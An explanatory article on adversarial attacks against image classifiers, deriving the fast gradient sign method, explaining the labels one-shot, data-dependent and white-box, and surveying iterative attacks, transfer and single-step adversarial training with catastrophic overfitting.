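# Classifying adversarial attacks as one-shot, data-dependent and white-box

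## The fast gradient attack and its three labels

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers usually study attacks on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "panda". The attacker changes the pixel values slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a different label. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

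Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) recount in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*, that spammers added characters to their emails to get past learned filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first demonstrated such attacks on deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found hardly visible perturbations that made an image network fail, and the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images.

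Many more attacks followed, and surveys sort them with short labels. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) label the most basic gradient-based attack one-shot, data-dependent and white-box. Roughly, this means that the attacker computes the model's gradient once, does so for a particular picture, and can look inside the model. The opposite labels are iterative, universal and black-box. Defining these labels exactly requires explaining how the attack works, which takes a little calculus.

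### Classifier, loss and input gradient

An input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier $f$ assigns a probability $f_c(x)$ to each class $c$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The clean input, before any attack, is $x_0$.

Engineers train a classifier using a loss, $J(f, x, c)$, which measures how wrong the classifier $f$ is on an example $x$ with correct label $c$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals $-\log f_c(x)$ for a single example. This loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

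A gradient is a list of slopes: how fast the loss changes when one number changes and all the others stay put. During training the engineer keeps the examples fixed and computes the slope for every weight (the adjustable numbers inside the model), then nudges the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker does the reverse. The weights stay fixed, the slopes are those of the input's own entries, and the attacker nudges the input so that the loss rises. The same algorithm, backpropagation, does the work in both cases, and one backward pass through the network delivers the slope for every pixel together. Call this list the input gradient:

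$$g = \nabla_x J(f, x_0, c).$$

### Limits, goals and the threat model

Without a limit on the change, the attack is trivial, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. So the attacker has to keep the perturbation $\delta$ within a budget, $\epsilon$, and choose how to measure its size. One option is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single entry, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Another is the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so a few can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

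Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it return a particular wrong label $c'$. Liu and colleagues formulate the targeted task in two ways. The attacker can look for the nearest input that the model labels $c'$, or can fix the allowed distance and maximize $f_{c'}$, the probability of class $c'$. For the untargeted task, the attacker only needs to lower $f_c$, the probability of the correct class.

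Then there is the manner of the change. In what Liu and colleagues call a perturbation attack, the attacker adds small noise across the input, so the result is $x_0 + \delta$. In a replacement attack the attacker overwrites a region with a pattern $v$:

$$x^* = x_0 \odot (1 - m) + v \odot m,$$

where $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Specially designed glasses that defeat face recognition are of this kind, as are printed patches on clothing. Nobody needs the pattern inside the mask to be faint.

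A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Yuan and colleagues adopt a typical one, in which the attacker arrives after training, can alter inputs but not the model or its training data, and wants to cause wrong outputs rather than, say, extract private information from the training set. A threat model should also include the attacker's budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defence under the limit its designers had claimed it could withstand, such as an L-infinity budget of 0.031, because breaking a defence with a larger change would not have disproved the claim.

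### From explanation to attack

Liu and colleagues approach the fast gradient attack through interpretability, the study of why models give the outputs they do, whereas most textbooks present it as an optimisation problem.

Their starting point is a technique from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. For a linear model the ranking is easy. The score is $w^T x + b$, and an entry of $w$ with a large magnitude marks an important pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, by a first-order Taylor expansion. In the notation of Liu and colleagues:

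$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^T (x - x_0), \qquad w_c = \nabla_x f_c(x_0).$$

The vector $w_c$ now has the same role as $w$ in the linear model. Simonyan and colleagues drew the magnitudes of its entries as a picture, called a saliency map. The bright pixels are those that need the least change to affect the score the most, and they should lie on the object. The maps were good enough to locate objects in photographs, with a top-5 error of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, even though the network was trained only on image labels, without object positions.

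Liu and colleagues then turn this explanation into an attack. Since $w_c$ lists how strongly each pixel supports the prediction, it also gives the direction in which the prediction is easiest to undo. The attack sets $x - x_0 = -w_c$.

This is almost the attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had published six years earlier under the name fast gradient sign method, usually FGSM:

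$$x^* = x_0 + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f, x_0, c)\big).$$

Two differences remain. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss where the explanation uses the gradient of the class probability, and FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry. The former difference disappears with cross-entropy, because by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x J(f, x_0, c) = -\nabla_x \log f_c(x_0) = -\frac{1}{f_c(x_0)} \nabla_x f_c(x_0) = -\frac{w_c}{f_c(x_0)}.$$

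Dividing by the probability $f_c(x_0)$ changes the vector's length but not its direction, because the probability is positive. Gradient ascent on the loss therefore moves the input in the direction opposite to the explanation.

The match is slightly less exact than this suggests. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, because they had noticed in a companion experiment that a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. With more than two classes, the gradients of the raw score and the probability generally point in different directions, so the match holds for an explanation of the probability but only loosely for the original kind of saliency map. A saliency map also keeps only the gradient's magnitudes, while FGSM keeps only its signs.

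### Why the sign

That last step looks wasteful. Why would an attacker throw away the size of each slope? The answer lies in the L-infinity limit.

The attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget. Replace the loss by its linear approximation, $J(x_0) + g^T \delta$. The first term is fixed, so what remains is to maximise

$$g^T\delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

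Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel can shift by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so the sum splits into $n$ separate problems. The best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$ when $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\epsilon$ when it is negative. Even a pixel with a tiny slope gets the full shift, because shifting it less would not let any other pixel shift more. Hence $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$, and the loss rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient.

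Under an L2 limit the pixels compete for one allowance, and it pays to spend it where the slopes are steep. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^T\delta \le \|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, with equality exactly when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best step is therefore the raw gradient direction, scaled to the budget,

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

and the loss rises by about $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, proves both cases for a linear classifier and carries them over to deep networks by the same linearisation.

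For example, a gradient might have two entries, 10 and 1. With an L2 budget of 1, a step in the gradient direction raises the linearised loss by about 10.05. A step of the same length in the sign direction, which changes both input coordinates by the same amount, raises it by about 7.78. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the sign step raises it by 11, more than any other step within that limit.

Both formulas are cases of one rule. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) and *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) each derive the best linearised step for a general Lp limit, of which L2 and L-infinity are members:

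$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i) \left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

For $p = 2$ we get $q = 2$, so the exponent is 1 and the step is the normalised gradient. As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1 and the exponent goes to 0, so all the magnitudes become 1 and only the signs of the gradient's entries remain.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) includes a lemma on the error introduced by linearising the loss. The sign step and the normalised gradient step each reach the highest loss possible within their own perturbation limit, up to an error of order $\epsilon^2$. Halving the budget therefore reduces the error to roughly a quarter, and for very small budgets it is small. The lemma does not establish how large the error is at the budgets used in practice, and it can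 be large when the loss is strongly curved.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a more recent paper on fast adversarial training, explains where the error comes from. The optimal perturbation satisfies the same general formula, but with the gradient taken at the perturbed input, $x_0 + \delta$. This is circular, since the attacker needs $\delta$ to find $\delta$. The single-step attack avoids this by using the gradient at $x_0$ instead. The paper also notes that the sign function jumps as a slope passes through zero, whereas for $q > 1$ the single step changes smoothly with the gradient.

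The targeted version needs only a change of label and of direction. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the wanted class $c'$ and subtracts:

$$x^* = x_0 - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f, x_0, c')\big).$$

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a variant in which $c'$ is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A random target would also work, but it might only cause the network to misclassify one breed of dog as another.

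### A classifier with 100 inputs

A logistic classifier computes a score $s = w^T x + b$ and converts it to a probability with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 gives a probability of one half. Suppose the classifier has 100 input features, every weight is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and a clean input from the positive class gets a score of 0.5. The classifier then gives the correct class a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and classifies the input correctly.

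The input gradient of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(s))\,w$, or about $-0.38\,w$, so each component has the opposite sign to its weight. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM therefore lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each shift lowers the score by $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so the 100 shifts together lower it by 1, from 0.5 to $-0.5$. The probability of the correct class falls from about 0.62 to 0.38, and the label flips. Any $\epsilon$ above 0.05 would have flipped it.

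Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.1, because each input is equally likely to move up or down by 0.1 and the contributions mostly cancel. Flipping the label requires lowering the score by 0.5, which fewer than one random pattern in a million would do. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT, likewise note that in real networks random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, while a step in the FGSM direction often does.

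Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs $n$, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. If the toy classifier had 10,000 inputs with weights of the same size, a budget just above 0.0005 would flip a score of 0.5. An 8-bit image cannot represent a change that small, because its brightness steps are 1/255 apart.

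FGSM is exact for a logistic classifier, meaning that no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget does more harm. The linear estimate of the loss after the attack is too low (0.85, against a true value of 0.97), but this doesn't affect the best direction, because a higher loss always means a lower score here. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks still behave linearly enough for the attack to work, because their designers choose components that make training easy, such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero or pass their input through unchanged. Mądry and colleagues point out that a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear in its input. How far the attacker can move the input before crossing into a piece with a different slope varies from model to model.

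### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of model from the early 2010s, mostly using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but also CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The models included maxout networks, a strong design at the time, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
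|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% on clean images) | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

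The last line matters for the linear explanation because the units of an RBF network respond strongly only near a stored point, which makes the network among the least linear of these models. FGSM still caused errors in over half the cases, but the network made them with very low confidence. Averaging twelve networks, by contrast, provided almost no defence.

The two values of epsilon are not comparable, and both are larger than they may sound. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and leaves visible grey noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the digits are essentially black and white and people still read them without trouble. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation and is a poor measure of the change in brightness on a screen.

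The paper's famous picture shows a much fainter attack on GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Epsilon is 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling. GoogLeNet labels the original photograph a panda with 58% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99%, according to rounded figures on slides from the University of Toronto. That is a single image chosen for illustration. For ImageNet more broadly, Akhtar and Mian cite later tests by Kurakin and colleagues, in which FGSM produced top-1 error rates of 63 to 69% with epsilon from 2 to 32, evidently on the 0-to-255 scale. Making epsilon sixteen times as large raised the error rate by at most six points, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that keeps rising linearly.

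The method was designed to be fast. Szegedy and colleagues had found their perturbations with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow for producing adversarial examples in bulk. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted large numbers of them for training. When they mixed fresh FGSM examples into the training of a maxout network, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

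These numbers are historical and don't measure how strong attacks are. Carlini and Wagner stressed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was built to be fast rather than optimal. By 2018, Mądry and colleagues were strongly discouraging its use for testing defences, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps per example, whereas FGSM runs one.

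### How the labels attach

Having derived the attack from an explanation, Liu and colleagues place it in their taxonomy with a short reason for each label.

It is one-shot, they write, "since we only perform interpretation once". The attacker computes one gradient, at $x_0$, takes one step, and never asks whether the slopes have changed at the new position. In an iterative attack, the attacker recomputes the gradient, or an estimate of it, and updates the perturbation several times. (Some authors use "one-shot" for an attacker who gets a single try at the target, which is a different condition.)

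The fast gradient attack is data-dependent because the direction of the perturbation depends on $x_0$. A different photograph gives a different gradient and so a different pattern of signs. In a universal attack, by contrast, the attacker chooses one perturbation for many inputs before seeing them.

FGSM is white-box because the attacker has access to the model's gradients, and computing them by backpropagation requires the weights and the architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all before the final attempt. Liu and colleagues elsewhere describe a white-box attacker as someone who knows everything about the model, possibly including the training data. FGSM needs much less, only one gradient and the correct label.

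The data-dependent label describes how an attacker obtains a perturbation, but it doesn't determine how many inputs the perturbation would work on. In the toy classifier, the gradient is a multiple of $w$ for every input, so running FGSM on one positive input gives a perturbation that lowers the score of every other positive input by exactly the same amount. The perturbation is effectively universal, even though the procedure that produced it is data-dependent. The distinction matters more in a deep network, where the gradient varies from input to input.

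Liu and colleagues apply the three labels to both untargeted FGSM and a targeted attack with L-BFGS, but "one-shot" fits the second less well. For the targeted attack, they show that the gradient at the starting point $x_0$ agrees with the explanation for the target class. That step is one-shot, but L-BFGS then takes many more, with a new gradient each time, and Yuan and colleagues accordingly list the attack of Szegedy and colleagues as iterative. The sensible reading is that "one-shot" covers FGSM and the first step of the L-BFGS attack, but not the full search.

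None of the three distinctions was new in 2020. Yuan and colleagues had already separated one-time from iterative attacks, individual from universal perturbations, and white-box from black-box knowledge. Their table lists FGSM as one-time, individual and white-box, which are the same three labels in slightly different words. Akhtar and Mian define one-shot methods by a single computation, such as one gradient of the loss, and count the L2 version of the fast gradient attack among them. They also specify that a "universal" perturbation works on nearly any image, whether or not it transfers to other models. This clarification was needed because another 2018 survey, *Adversarial Examples: A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*, uses "universal" for attacks that work against all models.

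## One gradient computation or many

FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step. An iterative attack divides the same budget into smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

The simplest iterative attack is FGSM repeated with a small step size $\alpha$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call it the basic iterative method. The attacker starts at $x^{(0)} = x_0$ and computes

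$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f, x^{(t)}, c)\big)\Big).$$

Each step now computes the gradient at the current image $x^{(t)}$. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value, the clip function moves it back to the limit. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 scale for $\epsilon = 16$. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after 16 steps, which leaves four extra steps for pixels that change direction.

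Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them. Under an L-infinity limit it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta$, with each entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x_0 + \delta$.
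3. Move each entry of $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project $\delta$ back into the budget, which here means cutting any entry beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to $\pm\epsilon$. Cut pixel values back to the valid range too.
5. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is done.

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under an L2 limit of $\epsilon$, the attacker scales any longer perturbation down to length $\epsilon$. The name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

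A careful attacker runs the procedure from several random starts and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. To see how much the start matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out an isolated point of higher loss that gradient methods rarely reach.

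### Why one step can fail

Take a model with a single input and let $d$ be the change to it. Suppose that the loss, counted from its value at the clean input, is

$$J(d) = d - 5d^2, \qquad |d| \le 0.3.$$

The slope of the loss is $1 - 10d$, which equals 1 at the clean input. FGSM therefore moves to $d = 0.3$, where the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.3. The loss actually changes by $0.3 - 0.45 = -0.15$, so the attacked input is easier for the model than the clean one.

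With steps of 0.05, the attacker first reaches $d = 0.05$, where the loss is 0.0375 and the slope is still positive at 0.5. The next step leads to $d = 0.1$. The slope there is zero and the attack stops, at a loss of 0.05, which is the highest value anywhere within the budget. (It's a convenient step size. Steps of 0.04 would end up hopping between 0.08 and 0.12, with a loss of 0.048 at both.)

A single full step is the best possible attack for any budget up to 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.2 it overshoots the peak but still raises the loss, and above 0.2 it lowers the loss. This toy loss has one peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the iterative attack. When a loss has several peaks, small steps lead to whichever one lies uphill from the start, so attackers use random restarts.

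Real networks can behave like this too. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained on single-step examples for which some perturbed images have a lower loss than the clean images they came from. It calls these images "abnormal adversarial examples".

One gradient step still works against networks trained on PGD attacks, but less well than several steps. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points, compared with 20-step PGD.

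### Strength and transfer

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet with four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They used 1,000 images to make adversarial examples on each network, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested them on all four. Besides FGSM and the basic iterative method, they ran an iterative attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

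| Attack | Error rate on the attacked network | Error rate on the other networks | Transfer rate of successful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 45–55% | 47–59% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 40–51% | 30–46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100% | 27–35% | 9–15% |

Attacks that more reliably fooled the network they were run on were worse at fooling other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they run on, though they didn't test this. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for an attacker without access to the target.

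The size of that advantage depends on the measure. The last column covers only images that the attacked network got right when clean and wrong when perturbed, so it describes an attacker who checks the examples on a surrogate model first. The column before it covers all the images, including the roughly 22% that Inception v3 gets wrong even without perturbation. On that measure, FGSM and the basic iterative method are almost level, with error rates of 52% and 51% from one Inception v3 to its twin. FGSM leads again if a network is allowed five guesses per image, with error rates of 22–30% on the other networks against 13–19% for the basic iterative method. The least-likely-class attack hardly transfers on any of these measures.

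### Training on single-step examples

The extra computation from taking more steps matters most in adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. $N$-step PGD adds $N$ gradient computations to every weight update, so early researchers hoped that single-step examples would be enough.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 in this way on 50 machines, replacing half of each batch with single-step examples aimed at the least likely class. Under the same attack with a budget of 16, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. But the network remained vulnerable to attacks of twenty steps. Its accuracy was 23.2% under the basic iterative method, slightly worse than the 25.9% of an ordinary network, and 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class attack.

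A network trained and tested with FGSM did better on attacked images than on clean ones, classifying 87.0% of the attacked images correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 76.6% of the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the pattern of plus and minus signs it adds to an image depends on that label. The transformation is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to infer the label from the pattern. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an FGSM example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

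Label leaking vanished with an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are more varied. It also vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. They recommended that testers replace the true label with the model's prediction or target another class. Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. Goodfellow's FGSM-trained classifier leaked only 79 labels out of 10,000.

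Mądry and colleagues varied the size of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and trained each on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. With large budgets, the FGSM-trained networks overfitted to FGSM and showed no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD because the loss was often close enough to linear for both attacks to find similar examples. The toy loss shows the same dependence on the budget.

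Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation. Single-step training only requires a low loss at the one point that the attack reaches. A network can achieve this by keeping the loss low everywhere within the budget, which is what the engineer wants. It can also achieve it by bending the loss close to each image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and the attack produces a feeble perturbation:

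$$J(f, x_{\text{FGSM}}, c) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(f, x_0 + \delta, c).$$

They found signs of such bending in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained network also had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so the loss around the images had not become flat. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were weak even against undefended networks.

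If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can step away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues moved each image by a random $\pm\epsilon/2$ per pixel and used the other half of the budget for a gradient step. Against the adversarially trained network, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient computations and no random move reached only 58.3%, because it took its first step along a misleading gradient. On an ordinary Inception v3, the two-step attack did better, as is usual, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the randomised single step.

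Training on the randomised attack doesn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of that attack's examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead added training examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training can't influence. This reduced Inception v3's highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%. Iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients still fooled it about as often as before.

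### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 most researchers had given up on FGSM for training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) then showed that a small change could make it work. The method starts from a random perturbation drawn from the whole budget, takes one FGSM step slightly longer than $\epsilon$, and clips the result. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, measured against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

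| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
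| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network at first becomes fairly robust. Then, within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rises. An engineer who watches only the FGSM loss will miss the failure. Wong and colleagues recommend running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopping training when the accuracy collapses.

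They suspected that the training examples lacked variety. FGSM from the clean image shifts almost every pixel by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller shifts. Consistent with this, their PGD attacks on a collapsed network produced more pixel shifts between zero and the limit than their attacks on a robust network did. In the toy loss, too, the harmful shift is 0.1, but the single step goes to 0.3.

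Others doubted that variety was the reason the random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that starting at random and then clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, which helps because the linear approximation is better over short distances. They also found that the random start helps less with larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, single-step training from a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with 10-step PGD.

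*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an experiment that trained a network using plain FGSM, without a random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network overfitted. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while a network trained with a random start but without switching to PGD overfitted after about 15,000 batches. If that's right, the ability to recover is what matters, and a random start is one way to get it.

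### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing explanations and fixes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. Label leaking is similar in that the perturbation also becomes a signal the network can use.

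In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255, close to the training value of 8/255, but dropped sharply for steps of only 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image instead.

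Teymourian and colleagues also vary the step length, but limit it according to the curvature of the loss. They compare the gradient used to make the adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example, which training computes anyway. If the two point in different directions, the loss is curving and the steps should be shorter. In one FGSM run, this comparison began to indicate a problem around batch 3775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. They report that their method prevents the collapse on all their datasets and networks with the same settings.

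The collapse can be abrupt. In a CIFAR-10 run from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the training with frequent snapshots, most of the fall took about 75 batches. Over roughly the same stretch, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% and the training loss barely changed, so nothing in the training process pushed the weights back.

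But a running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan therefore resets the weights to this average whenever accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. He also adds loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. The next table gives accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255. All the figures except Pan's own come from a benchmark he published with a colleague earlier that year.

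| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, an earlier single-step method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the best snapshot from each run, which amounts to stopping early. The best single-step methods now match multi-step training on these three datasets of small images, and Pan's takes about half as long. It's less clear whether the collapse is solved. Pan did only three or four training runs per dataset and notes that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53% even if four runs show no collapse. Without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs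 collapsed. The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too, and one of the collapsed runs went undetected because its accuracy on the validation images stayed high.

An iterative test can also be too weak to reveal the problem. On one of Pan's collapsed networks, accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, while ten steps destroyed it. Three steps of that size, starting from the clean image, can't reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Engineers therefore still need multi-step PGD to check the result, even where they no longer need it for training.

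### What "one-shot" can mean

In all these experiments, "single-step" refers to the number of gradient computations. Kurakin and colleagues define their one-step methods in exactly this way. The word "one-shot" is less precise, and it can mean any of the following:

- **One gradient computation.** The attacker computes one gradient or explanation and takes one step.
- **One chance to attack.** The attacker can present only one adversarial example to the target, however long it took to prepare.
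- **One query.** The attacker can send the target one input and see the output, perhaps to improve a later attempt.
- **One frame.** In visual tracking, a model follows an object through a video, starting from its position in the first frame. A one-shot attack on a tracker changes only that frame, but the attacker may need many gradients to work out the change.

Liu and colleagues use "one-shot" in two of these senses. When introducing the types of attack in their survey, they use it for a restriction on attackers, who "have only one chance to generate adversarial samples", while iterative attackers can take several steps to find a better direction. They also use it to describe an algorithm, calling the fast gradient attack one-shot because the attacker interprets the model once.

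An attack can be limited to one attempt without being limited to one gradient computation, and vice versa. Someone who has a copy of a face-recognition model can run thousands of PGD steps on it before walking up to the camera once. A spammer can compute a single gradient for each message and send a new message every minute. In a 2017 competition that Tramèr and colleagues entered, contestants submitted attacks that couldn't interact with the defences they would face. They had one chance at each image, but this didn't limit the number of gradients they could compute on surrogate models.

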